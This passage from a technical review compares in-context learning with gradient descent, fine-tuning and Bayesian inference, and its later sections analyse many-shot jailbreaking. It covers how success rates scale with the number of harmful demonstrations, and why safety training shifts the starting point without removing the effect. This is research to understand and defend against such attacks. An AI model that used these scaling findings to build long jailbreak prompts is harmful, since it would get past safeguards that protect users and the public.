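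They also used the analogy to design a new form of attention. Momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent, averages recent gradients, so they added a running average of recent value vectors to the attention output. In a model with 350 million weights, this raised average accuracy on six few-shot tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. The analogy was useful here, but the result is weak evidence that ordinary attention performs gradient descent. As they note, the change also makes the model favour recent tokens, which had already been found to help language models.

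### Untrained models get similar scores

Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller model with a more demanding baseline in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). Random vectors are easy to beat because two changes to the same network may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to learning. They therefore ran the whole procedure on models with random weights. Such models can't learn in context, so any similarity must come from the architecture, the inputs or the measure.

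On the attention output, the untrained models did at least as well as the trained one. Across the five tasks in this comparison, the trained model and a model with entirely random weights both averaged about 0.09, while a model that kept only its trained embeddings and layer normalisation averaged about 0.12. The comparison of changes in attention maps is more favourable to the original claim, with the trained model averaging about 0.22, against 0.15 and 0.10 for the untrained ones. Pretraining may therefore bring the two methods closer in where the model attends, but there is no sign that it does so for the attention output.

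Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original attention-output measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length one before subtracting the output of the unchanged model. Suppose that output is $z$, and that demonstrations and fine-tuning add two unrelated random vectors, $r$ and $r'$. Both are at right angles to $z$ and to each other, and each has a squared length of $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. The new outputs $z+r$ and $z+r'$ then have length $2\lVert z\rVert$. After scaling, the two changes point in the directions $r-z$ and $r'-z$, and their cosine is

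$$\frac{(r-z)^{\top}(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert}=\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert}=\frac14$$

Without the scaling, the cosine would be 0. Both original scores, 0.186 and 0.225, are below this 1/4. In practice, the size of the error depends on how large the changes are compared with $z$. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, their average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

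### Fine-tuning uses information from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to expect a mismatch, which they call layer causality. When a model reads demonstrations, the activations at layer 5, for example, can depend only on the layers before it. Fine-tuning computes the error at the model's final output and passes it back through all the layers, so the change to layer 5's weights also depends on every later layer.

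A model could avoid this problem if its early layers contained a working copy of a smaller network, including the calculations needed to train it. Deutch and colleagues cite a proof by Panigrahi and colleagues that a transformer can do this for a smaller transformer, but they know of no evidence that real models do. The hand-built regression layers don't have this problem, because the gradient for a linear regression needs only the current error and the input.

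To see how much layer causality matters, they designed a form of fine-tuning that respects it. Each layer predicts the next token by passing its activation directly to the model's output stage, and the error on that prediction is used to update only that layer. This raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and that of changes in the attention maps from 0.267 to 0.336, although both measures fell on AGNews.

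The improvement is in the expected direction, but the match remains poor. A cosine of 0.167 means the two changes are about 80 degrees apart, with less than 3% of the squared length of one lying along the other. The new method also produced much larger gradients, and the researchers could not rule out that this caused part of the improvement. They also note that their measures assume a matching step in every layer and so could miss a correspondence confined to some layers.

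Newer models show the same kind of mismatch. *IA2* (2025) compares activations in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion to 4 billion weights, using 100 test queries from each of several datasets. After a model was fine-tuned on the demonstrations until training converged, its activations had low similarity to those of the original model prompted with the demonstrations.

### The order of the demonstrations

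Shen and colleagues tested the effect of example order by giving LLaMA-7B the same eight AGNews demonstrations in ten different orders. They also fine-tuned the model on the examples in each order, using full gradient descent, SGD or Adam. They then compared how much the predicted probabilities over the whole vocabulary varied between orders. The probabilities varied much more with the demonstrations in the prompt than after fine-tuning with any of the three methods. They found a similar difference in Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

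The order of the examples in a prompt affects how a model responds, which rules out full gradient descent because its result doesn't depend on order. But Deutch and colleagues reply that the original comparison used SGD, which is also sensitive to order. The case against SGD therefore depends on how much the results vary with order, and for SGD the learning rate strongly affects this.

The earlier example with a single weight shows why. With learning rate $\eta$, one pass over the two examples moves the weight from zero to $6\eta-8\eta^2$ in one order and to $6\eta-4\eta^2$ in the other. The total change is roughly proportional to $\eta$, but the difference between the orders is $4\eta^2$. Reducing $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the total change by about nine and the difference between the orders by 100.

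Shen and colleagues used learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0005, while all but one of the 12 rates in the original test were 0.0005 or higher. They trained for 200 passes, measured the effect of order only every 20 passes, and found that it shrank as training continued. This is unsurprising, since a large model can learn eight examples almost perfectly in any order. Their results are good evidence that in-context learning doesn't work like a long training run, but the researchers didn't test one pass at a high learning rate. A fairer test would measure the effect of order relative to the total change each method makes.

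### Comparing the output probabilities

Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE, the last two of which test whether one statement follows from another. They used one to eight demonstrations and fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, which they considered a plausible place for an internal model. They measured accuracy and how many of the ten most likely next tokens the two methods had in common.

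The overlap between prompting and fine-tuning was consistently lower than the overlap between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. But models fine-tuned with different learning rates or numbers of passes also had little overlap with each other. If fine-tuning doesn't produce one consistent set of probabilities, a poor match with any particular run is weaker evidence about in-context learning.

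The match was closest with a single demonstration. For each dataset, some version of fine-tuning then had almost the same accuracy as the prompted model, but the best version differed between datasets, and its output probabilities were still very different from the prompted model's.

Fine-tuning on eight examples worked badly. Using 512 raised accuracy from 42% to 69% on AGNews, from 49% to 75% on SST-2 and from 36% to 65% on RTE, which made fine-tuning comparable to prompting with a few demonstrations. Shen and colleagues suggest that demonstrations help the model recognise a task it has already learned, whereas fine-tuning on very few examples overfits, meaning the model learns the particular examples instead of the task.

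Training for 200 passes on eight examples makes overfitting likely, so this experiment probably exaggerates the difference. The original test used a lighter recipe that avoided this problem, and demonstrations still did better almost every time. The size of their advantage depends on the recipe, but on familiar tasks with few examples, they did better in both experiments. Shen and colleagues also found no clear change in the gap between demonstrations and fine-tuning when they compared models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

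Their evidence from the density of real weight matrices is less convincing, since a change of coordinates could make the zeros in the hand-built regression layer nonzero. They also compared versions of GPT-J saved between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pretraining, and found that the weights kept changing while the model's ability to learn in context stayed about the same. An equivalence therefore can't require one exact set of weights, but many different sets could still implement the same algorithm.

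### Learning an unfamiliar language

Familiar tasks make it hard to separate learning from recognition. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, April 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial languages, in which a random grammar generates strings of symbols. It reports results for 18 open models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights. Each model received the same strings, as training data or in its prompt, with no instructions.

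A model's score is the chance that it gives a random valid string a higher probability than a random string with a single error, so guessing gives 0.5. After fine-tuning on 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral.

Given the same number of strings, fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning, though a few models came close in context. This reverses the result for film reviews and news topics, probably because a prompt is better at selecting a skill the model already has than at teaching a new one. In-context learning also depended more on the choice of symbols. It did worst when the same grammar used tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining, which affected fine-tuning much less.

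Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the strings that were easy or difficult to learn in context were also easy or difficult to learn through fine-tuning. The correlation between the two methods' losses was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples rose. The methods were therefore most alike when both had learned only part of the language. This weakens the case for using the gradient-descent view to predict the effects of very long prompts, although the experiments didn't include the largest models or context windows.

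Repeating the strings improved fine-tuning for most models but made results worse when done in the prompt. The median number of passes needed for the best fine-tuned results was 7.5 for Llama 2 and 37 for Llama 3. Ghosh and colleagues explain that repeats in the prompt take up space that new strings could have used. A more basic reason may also be that a second training pass takes further gradient steps, while softmax attention over an exactly duplicated set of tokens gives the same average as before.

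### Using a fact in both directions

The two methods can also differ in what a model can infer from the same information. A model fine-tuned on the sentence "B's mother is A" often can't answer the question "Who is A's son?", a failure called the reversal curse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model of unpublished size.

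One dataset contained 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. The model had to choose the name that matched a description, and for the celebrities in the test, the dataset always put the name before the description. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, well below chance, because it chose wrong names that it had seen in the answer position during training.

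The difference makes sense because training on a name followed by a description raises the probability of the description after the name, but not necessarily of the name after the description. In a prompt, the activations for the description can contain information about the name before it. When the question repeats the description, the model can attend to the earlier copy and retrieve that information.

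Prompting's advantage was smaller in other tests. One used 100 comparisons between made-up creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Another used about 2,200 short articles describing a hierarchy of categories, with invented words in place of the real ones. In the second test, the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same answers. Prompting was still better at reversals and at combining two facts, but both methods did poorly on categories that the articles mentioned only once.

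These experiments used statements of fact instead of demonstrations, so they test a broader claim than the one about worked examples. Most of them used invented words, and all the main results come from one model. Still, they show that a model can draw different conclusions from the same information depending on whether it gets that information from the prompt or from fine-tuning.

Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by putting the training text in a model's prompt, asking the model to write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from it, and adding these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked better than prompting with the original text. The weights can evidently store these inferences, but ordinary gradient descent on the original text doesn't produce them.

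### Fine-tuning can damage in-context learning

If demonstrations acted like further fine-tuning, adding them to the prompt of a model already fine-tuned on the same task should have roughly the same effect as training it a little longer. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* gives a simple case in which they do harm instead. It analyses one linear attention layer that first learned to do regression from demonstrations and was then fine-tuned to predict one particular linear function without any.

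The table shows that function's error beyond the unavoidable noise, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. It assumes five inputs and, in the last column, unlimited demonstrations.

| Training | Error without demonstrations | Error with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all the attention matrices | 0 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning only the value matrix | 0.22 | 0.01 |

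The fully fine-tuned layer stores the target function in its value matrix. It no longer compares the query with the other inputs, so it gives every token equal weight and averages the function's values over them. Without demonstrations, the query is the only token, so the answer is right. With many demonstrations, the average approaches zero because the inputs are as often negative as positive. Fine-tuning only the value matrix leaves the comparison between inputs intact, so the layer can still use demonstrations.

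The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it to answer humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, without demonstrations in the prompt. Full fine-tuning improved its accuracy without demonstrations but reduced its accuracy with seven. Training only the value matrices gave a comparable improvement without reducing accuracy with seven demonstrations.

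This is a problem for the strong correspondence, which treats in-context learning and fine-tuning as the same kind of change to the same weights. Fine-tuning can change the mechanism that learns from demonstrations, whereas demonstrations don't change the stored weights. In-context learning could still use gradient descent on an internal model, as it does in the linear layer before fine-tuning.

### Learning from scored answers

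The most favourable recent comparison concerns a different kind of example. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied prompts that contain several of a model's own answers to one question, each with a score. In July 2026, they compared the effect of such prompts with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. If the model has given $N$ answers with scores $r_1,\dots,r_N$ and an average score of $b$, REINFORCE changes the weights by

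$$\frac{\eta}{N}\big[(r_1-b)\,g_1+\dots+(r_N-b)\,g_N\big]$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the logarithm of answer $i$'s probability. Answers with above-average scores become more likely, and the others become less likely.

They first proved that a linear attention layer can produce a similar effect. In the proof, the keys encode the scores and the values encode the answers, so the layer adds $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_iy_i$ to the query's activation, where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $y_i$ is its vector. This matches a REINFORCE step on the activation only if the scores average zero and the model's output matrix is the identity. Like the regression constructions, the proof shows only that such a layer can exist.

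They then tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights on tasks including reading comprehension and grade-school mathematics. For each question, they sampled eight answers and measured how much the probability of each changed when all eight scored answers were in the prompt, and how much it changed after a single REINFORCE step. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was above 0.45 for every model and task.

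This is much higher than the 0.167 for attention outputs, but the figures are not comparable because each set contains only eight numbers, while an activation has thousands. The agreement may also come largely from the scores. REINFORCE is designed to favour answers with higher scores, and prompting tended to do the same. On the reading and mathematics tasks, the rank correlations between score and change under prompting were 0.49 to 0.74, and they almost disappeared when Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the scores. Two quite different mechanisms could both favour higher-scoring answers. A more demanding test would check whether prompting and REINFORCE also agree about answers that were not in the prompt.

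### How far these models are from current ones

The models with published sizes in these experiments have between 0.5 billion and 70 billion weights, so the largest is less than half the size of GPT-3, from 2020. Developers of leading models such as Claude Fable 5.2 generally don't publish their sizes, so it is hard to say exactly how large the gap is. Outsiders would also find it difficult to run this kind of comparison on those models, because they would need access to the activations and the ability to fine-tune the weights in a chosen way.

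The difference in the number of demonstrations matters just as much. Tests of the internals of the 1.3-billion-weight model used at most 32 demonstrations, and those on LLaMA-7B used at most eight, while a one-million-token window can hold thousands. The poor match in small models with short prompts means that anyone who relies on the strong correspondence in a frontier model with a very long prompt needs new evidence, though it doesn't establish how large the mismatch would be there.

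## Why do more examples change behaviour more?

Many demonstrations usually change a model's answers more than a few do, but the gradient-descent view explains this less easily than it seems to. Suppose the internal model has a single weight that starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and every demonstration has input 1 and answer 2. One gradient step on the average loss moves the weight to 0.2, whether the prompt contains one demonstration or a thousand. One step on the summed loss moves it by 0.2 for each demonstration, so the weight reaches the correct value of 2 with ten demonstrations but overshoots to 4 with twenty and 200 with a thousand.

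Softmax attention acts like an average over the demonstrations, while linear attention acts like a sum unless something divides by the number of demonstrations, as von Oswald and colleagues' projection matrix does. Adding demonstrations of exactly the same kind should not change the behaviour of a model that averages, so the effect of longer prompts must come from something other than the number of demonstrations alone.

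### Less noise, more attention or more steps

Real demonstrations vary, and an average over many of them is less noisy than an average over a few. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, analyse a toy model in which one attention head attends equally to the last token of every demonstration. The rest of the model depends on the demonstrations only through that head's output, $h_n$. Let $f$ be the probability of a given answer as a function of this output. If the demonstrations' separate contributions have mean $\bar v$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $\bar v$, then for large $n$

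$$\mathbb{E}\,f(h_n)\approx f(\bar v)+\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{trace}(H\Sigma)$$

The distance from the final probability halves each time the number of demonstrations doubles.

However, noise alone can't explain the large effects that Anil and colleagues measured. Claude 2.0 answered 0.4% of harmful requests about deception after one demonstration of compliance and 73% after 205. Suppose the model complies whenever the average passes some threshold, and the noise is symmetric. Any request that usually succeeds with a long prompt would then succeed at least half the time with a single demonstration, so the success rate with one demonstration would be at least half of 73%, or about 36%, rather than the measured 0.4%.

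A softmax average also includes tokens outside the demonstrations, such as those of the query and any instructions. If there are $n$ demonstrations of one token each and eight other tokens, all with the same attention score, the demonstrations' share of attention is $n/(n+8)$. This is 20% with two demonstrations, 50% with eight and 80% with 32. In gradient-descent terms, the layer takes a step on the average loss, and the step size grows with the number of demonstrations but stays below a fixed limit. This avoids both problems in the single-weight example. Real demonstrations contain many tokens with unequal scores, so their shares could be very different.

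More demonstrations could also mean more gradient steps, with each update building on the last, as in SGD. But if each demonstration needs new layers, as in Akyürek and colleagues' construction, a model soon runs out of layers.

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether demonstrations need to build on one another. They restricted each demonstration's attention to nearby ones and let only the query attend to the whole prompt. Accuracy was nearly the same as with full attention, so the benefit of a long prompt doesn't depend on a long chain of updates.

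Short chains may still matter. In one experiment, grouping 1,169 demonstrations by label lowered accuracy on one dataset by 25.7 percentage points. The researchers infer that demonstrations help more when the model processes them near others with different labels.

### Gains from hundreds of demonstrations

Bertsch and colleagues mainly studied models with about 7 billion weights on five classification datasets, such as sorting bank customers' messages by topic. For a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context window, increasing the demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 percentage points on average. Anil and colleagues cite *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) among studies in which the gains from adding demonstrations often shrank only after a very large number of them.

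Part of the gain comes from showing the model more of the possible labels. One of the datasets has 151 labels, and ten demonstrations can show at most ten of them. On that dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B also improved beyond the usual few demonstrations but levelled off quite early. Some of their improvement came from giving fewer invalid labels.

Bertsch and colleagues suggest that attention mostly picks out the demonstrations relevant to the query, and that a longer prompt is more likely to contain some. Choosing a single demonstration that shared words with the query, rather than a random one, raised accuracy on the banking messages by 51.5 points. With 1,500 demonstrations, the advantage was only 4.9 points. Their explanation fits Dragutinović and colleagues' kernel version of a gradient step, in which the demonstrations most similar to the query have the most influence.

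The benefit of more demonstrations also depends on the task. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) found that performance improved with more demonstrations in classification and summarisation, but showed no clear trend in translation and reasoning. On tasks where a model can do well by finding the most similar demonstrations, the best models performed well with up to 64,000 tokens. On tasks that required understanding all the demonstrations together, many models got much worse at 16,000.

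### Demonstrations as evidence

A different theory treats demonstrations as evidence about what kind of text the model is reading. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) note that a document usually keeps to one subject and style. To predict the next word, a model has to infer both from the words so far. The same ability lets it infer what the demonstrations in a prompt have in common. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on synthetic documents with this structure, and both learned in context. The LSTMs did so without attention, which is a problem for any theory that makes attention essential.

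Bayes' rule describes how the evidence should add up. Suppose a model normally acts as a polite assistant but also learned in pretraining how a rude character talks. Before any demonstrations, the odds that the prompt calls for the rude character are 1 to 1,000. Each rude answer in the prompt is twice as likely from the rude character as from the polite one, so each demonstration doubles the odds. After nine demonstrations the odds are 512 to 1,000, and after ten they are 1,024 to 1,000, just past even. The probability of the rude character after $n$ demonstrations is

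$$p(n)=\frac{2^n}{2^n+1000}$$

The table compares this probability with the share of attention in the eight-token illustration.

| Demonstrations | Share of attention (%) | Probability of the rude character (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 38 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 50 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 56 | 50.6 |
| 12 | 60 | 80.4 |
| 15 | 65 | 97.0 |
| 32 | 80 | over 99.9 |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve that stays low at first, rises steeply around the tenth demonstration and then levels off near 100%. Each demonstration adds the same amount, $\log 2$, to the log odds. The log odds therefore grow without limit, but converting them to a probability always gives a result below 1.

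A lower starting probability only delays the change. If the initial odds were 1 to a million instead of 1 to 1,000, the behaviour would become more likely than not at the twentieth demonstration. Anil and colleagues cite a theorem by Wolf and colleagues that, if a model does Bayesian inference over its context, then for any behaviour the model is capable of, there is a prompt long enough to elicit it.

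### Fitting the curves

Anil and colleagues measured how the probability of harmful answers changes with the number of demonstrations $n$. Averaging over requests, they found that the negative log-probability of a harmful answer follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ demonstrations})]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K$$

The constant $C$ sets the starting height of the curve, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is the value it approaches in very long prompts. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ when both axes are logarithmic.

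"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. With around 128 demonstrations, all five models adopted the harmful trait. For requests about misuse, the success rate of attacks on Claude 2.0 did not level off in tests with prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens.

The pattern also holds for harmless tasks. The pretrained model underlying Claude 2.0 followed power laws on six benchmarks, including tests of logic and general knowledge. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning.

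Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have larger exponents, so they learned faster from demonstrations. This may not be a general rule, because a formula with the same exponent for every model size accurately fit an older family of models on two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a competing formula from Bayes' rule. In its practical form, the model is choosing between the demonstrated task and an alternative. These have prior probabilities $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ and give the correct answer probabilities $P^+$ and $P^-$. The probability of the correct next answer is then

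$$p(n)=\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{\kappa n+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{\kappa n+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{\kappa n}+\rho^-(P^-)^{\kappa n}}$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ lets a demonstration count as more or less than one full update. With $\kappa=1$, $P^+=0.8$, $P^-=0.4$ and prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the probability starts near 0.4, reaches 0.6 at about the tenth demonstration and then approaches 0.8.

They compared this formula with three others. One set of tests used small transformers they had trained on Xie and colleagues' synthetic documents, and the other used seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The table shows the typical error of each fit as a fraction of the average probability. For the middle column of errors, they fitted the formulas to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest.

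| Formula | Shape | Small models, whole curve | Small models, predicting the rest | Language models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | $Cn^{-\alpha}+K$ | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | $C(1+n/n_c)^{-\alpha}+K$ | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | $C/(1+(n/n_c)^{-\alpha})+K$ | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | as above | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian formula was the best at predicting the small models' results on long prompts from their results on short ones. For the language models, most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Errors depended far more on the model than on the formula, ranging from about 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.29 for Gemma 2B. Arora and colleagues conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian inference but don't prove it, since other formulas fit as well.

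One of those other formulas, the logistic, can describe attention. It equals the share $n/(n+8)$ when $C=1$, $\alpha=1$, $n_c=8$ and $K=0$. A good logistic fit could therefore come from demonstrations taking a growing share of a softmax average, without the model inferring anything about tasks or characters.

Simple Bayesian inference also predicts faster convergence than a power law. In the example with the rude character, each extra demonstration eventually halves the remaining doubt, whereas under a power law each halving takes more demonstrations than the last. This difference doesn't settle the matter either, because an average over many requests with different rates of learning can look like a power law even if each request follows a much steeper curve.

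### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues also refitted their power law at several points during safety training. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the starting point of the curve, so harmful answers became less likely without demonstrations. Neither reduced the exponent, so further demonstrations still made harmful answers more likely at the same rate. Training directly on attacks with up to ten demonstrations gave the same result when they tested the model with up to 30. Anthropic's summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), describes such fine-tuning as having "merely delayed the jailbreak". Ackerman and Panickssery later found in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) that training on attacks did flatten the slope in Llama 3.1 8B.

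Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In their Bayesian fits, instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough demonstrations the posterior probability still rose to its maximum. They interpret this to mean that instruction tuning changes the prior probabilities of tasks but has little effect on what the model has learned about each one.

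Results from the small models suggest that the prior can't always be separated cleanly from what a model knows about the tasks. Light fine-tuning on one task mainly changed the prior, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before it shifted. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It changed more of what the models knew about the tasks, and all four formulas then fitted worse.

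The power law and the Bayesian formula both describe a delay, but they give different lengths for it. In the Bayesian example, making the rude character a thousand times less likely at the start adds ten demonstrations, however many the attack needed before. Under a power law with $K=0$, raising $C$ multiplies the number needed. A 20% increase in $C$ multiplies it by 1.44 if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and by about six if $\alpha$ is 0.1. So a developer who knows that safety training shifted the starting point still has to measure the slope to tell how much protection it provides in a long context window.

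### Predicting sudden shifts

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined the Bayesian S-curve with the power law. They assume that each further demonstration adds less evidence than the last, so the log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour are

$$\log\text{odds}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $b$ is the starting value, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ is the discount. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

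$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $b=-5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the crossover comes at 25 demonstrations. The probability of the behaviour is 12% with nine demonstrations, 27% with 16, 73% with 36 and 88% with 49. Testing the model with only nine would give little warning of what happens at 49. If safety training changed $b$ to $-10$, the crossover would move to 100.

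The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and five characters that the model normally avoids, such as a psychopath or a person who believes that life has no meaning. The model answered yes-or-no questions after up to 128 demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues also used steering vectors to push the model towards or away from each character. In their formula, steering by an amount $m$ adds $am$ to the log-odds. This has the same effect as changing the starting value, so it moves the crossover.

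The researchers fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. The predictions were good, but the held-out data differed in steering strength and not in the number of demonstrations, so they don't show that results from short prompts can be used to predict the effect of long ones. The researchers also chose behaviours they expected to reach nearly 100% within 128 demonstrations.

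The discount is the least Bayesian part of the formula, because if demonstrations are independent, an ideal Bayesian learner gives the hundredth demonstration as much weight as the first. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount because earlier studies had found power laws. It could reflect overlap between demonstrations, but it could equally reflect each demonstration getting a smaller share of a softmax average as more are added.

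### When gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference

For some problems the two accounts give the same answer. Suppose the internal model has one weight $w$, every input is 1, and the $n$ answers have mean $\bar y$. Before the demonstrations, $w$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the answers contain Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The Bayesian estimate of $w$ is

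$$\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}\,\bar y$$

One gradient step from zero on the average loss gives $\eta\bar y$, which matches the Bayesian estimate if the step size is $\eta=n/(n+\sigma^2/\tau^2)$. Softmax attention can supply this step size. If there are eight competing tokens with value vectors of zero, and all scores are equal, the layer outputs $\frac{n}{n+8}\bar y$. This is the Bayesian estimate when the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is eight times the prior variance $\tau^2$. In this case, the examples' share of attention equals the weight that the Bayesian estimate gives their average, and as $n$ grows, this share rises and the estimate becomes more confident.

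With several inputs, the Bayesian estimate under the same Gaussian assumptions is ridge regression. Gradient descent reaches this estimate exactly if the loss includes the right penalty on large weights and it runs to convergence. Without a penalty, gradient descent converges to the least-squares solution, and stopping early gives an approximation to ridge regression. If both methods go halfway to the least-squares solution in a direction where the inputs have variance 1, then where the variance is 4, ridge regression goes 80% of the way and gradient descent with small steps goes 94%. Where the variance is 1/4, ridge regression goes 20% of the way and gradient descent goes 16%.

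The match fails if the prior isn't Gaussian, for example when the model expects one of a few specific tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on fixed sets of tasks drawn from a broader distribution. They compared the models with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor assumes the current task comes from the training set, while the generalising predictor assumes it could be any task from the broader distribution. For linear regression, the generalising predictor is ridge regression.

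Suppose the training set contained only two functions, $y=x$ and $y=-x$, with noise of variance 0.25. After one demonstration with input 1 and answer 0.9, the memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to $y=x$ and predicts 1.00 for the same input. Ridge regression with a prior variance of 1 predicts 0.72. Gradient descent from zero with small steps would approach 0.9 without exceeding it, so a prediction of 1.00 is evidence that the model is inferring which known task it has been given.

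Wurgaft and colleagues found that models trained on few tasks acted like the memorising predictor, while models trained on many acted like the generalising one. Models trained on an intermediate number often generalised early in training and memorised later. On linear regression, a formula that mixes the two predictors using three fitted numbers accounted for 97% of the variation in the models' predictions.

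Gradient descent on a linear internal model can explain only part of this range. But the Bayesian description succeeds partly because researchers can choose the prior after seeing which predictor fits. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian depends on the assumptions.

### Telling the accounts apart

Both theories can explain an S-shaped curve, so finding one doesn't show which theory is right. Suppose an internal model outputs the log-odds of an answer, and each demonstration adds the same gradient to it. After $n$ demonstrations the log-odds are $b+cn$, the same equation as for the rude character. Both theories can also explain a change in the starting point after safety training, since $b$ can stand for either the internal model's starting weights or a prior.

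Testing for a ceiling on the effect would be more informative. If demonstrations act only through a share of a softmax average, the log-odds follow $b+c\,n/(n+8)$ and can never exceed $b+c$. Strong enough safety training could then push $b$ so low that no number of demonstrations would make a harmful answer likely. If evidence instead accumulates without limit, enough demonstrations would overcome any finite reduction in $b$. Anil and colleagues' misuse tests showed no plateau, which favours accumulation, at least up to 70,000 tokens, although a larger number of competing tokens would also delay a ceiling.

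Bayesian inference and full gradient descent both ignore the order of independent examples, but order affects real models, which counts against exact versions of both theories. Bertsch and colleagues found that reordering changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 demonstrations as with ten, so both theories may be better approximations in long prompts. However, grouping demonstrations by label still hurts performance substantially, which neither theory predicts.

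Falck, Wang and Holmes tested a stricter requirement in *Is in-context learning in large language models Bayesian?* (2024). Suppose a model gives a coin a 30% chance of landing heads, then generates the next flip from that prediction and adds it to the prompt. Its new prediction will depend on whether the flip was heads or tails, but for a Bayesian learner the two possible predictions must average 30%. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), language models violate this rule, called the martingale property. They can still be close to Bayesian on average, which is all the fitted curves measure.

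Repeating demonstrations is another way to test these explanations. The simplest Bayesian calculation treats every demonstration as independent, so ten copies of one example count as much as ten different examples. A learner that recognised the copies would gain almost nothing from the extra ones. In a softmax average, copies take attention from other tokens without reducing the noise. Ghosh and colleagues found that repetition in the prompt was harmful, which doesn't fit the simplest Bayesian calculation, though the copies also displaced new examples.

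Copying is another possible explanation, and it needs neither gradient descent nor inference about a hidden task. Transformers contain attention heads, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (May 2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues tested copying against Bayesian inference in Llama 3.1 8B. They arranged 16 words in a grid or a ring and gave the model long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model had to name a neighbour of the last word, which it could do by copying earlier pairs or by working out the arrangement.

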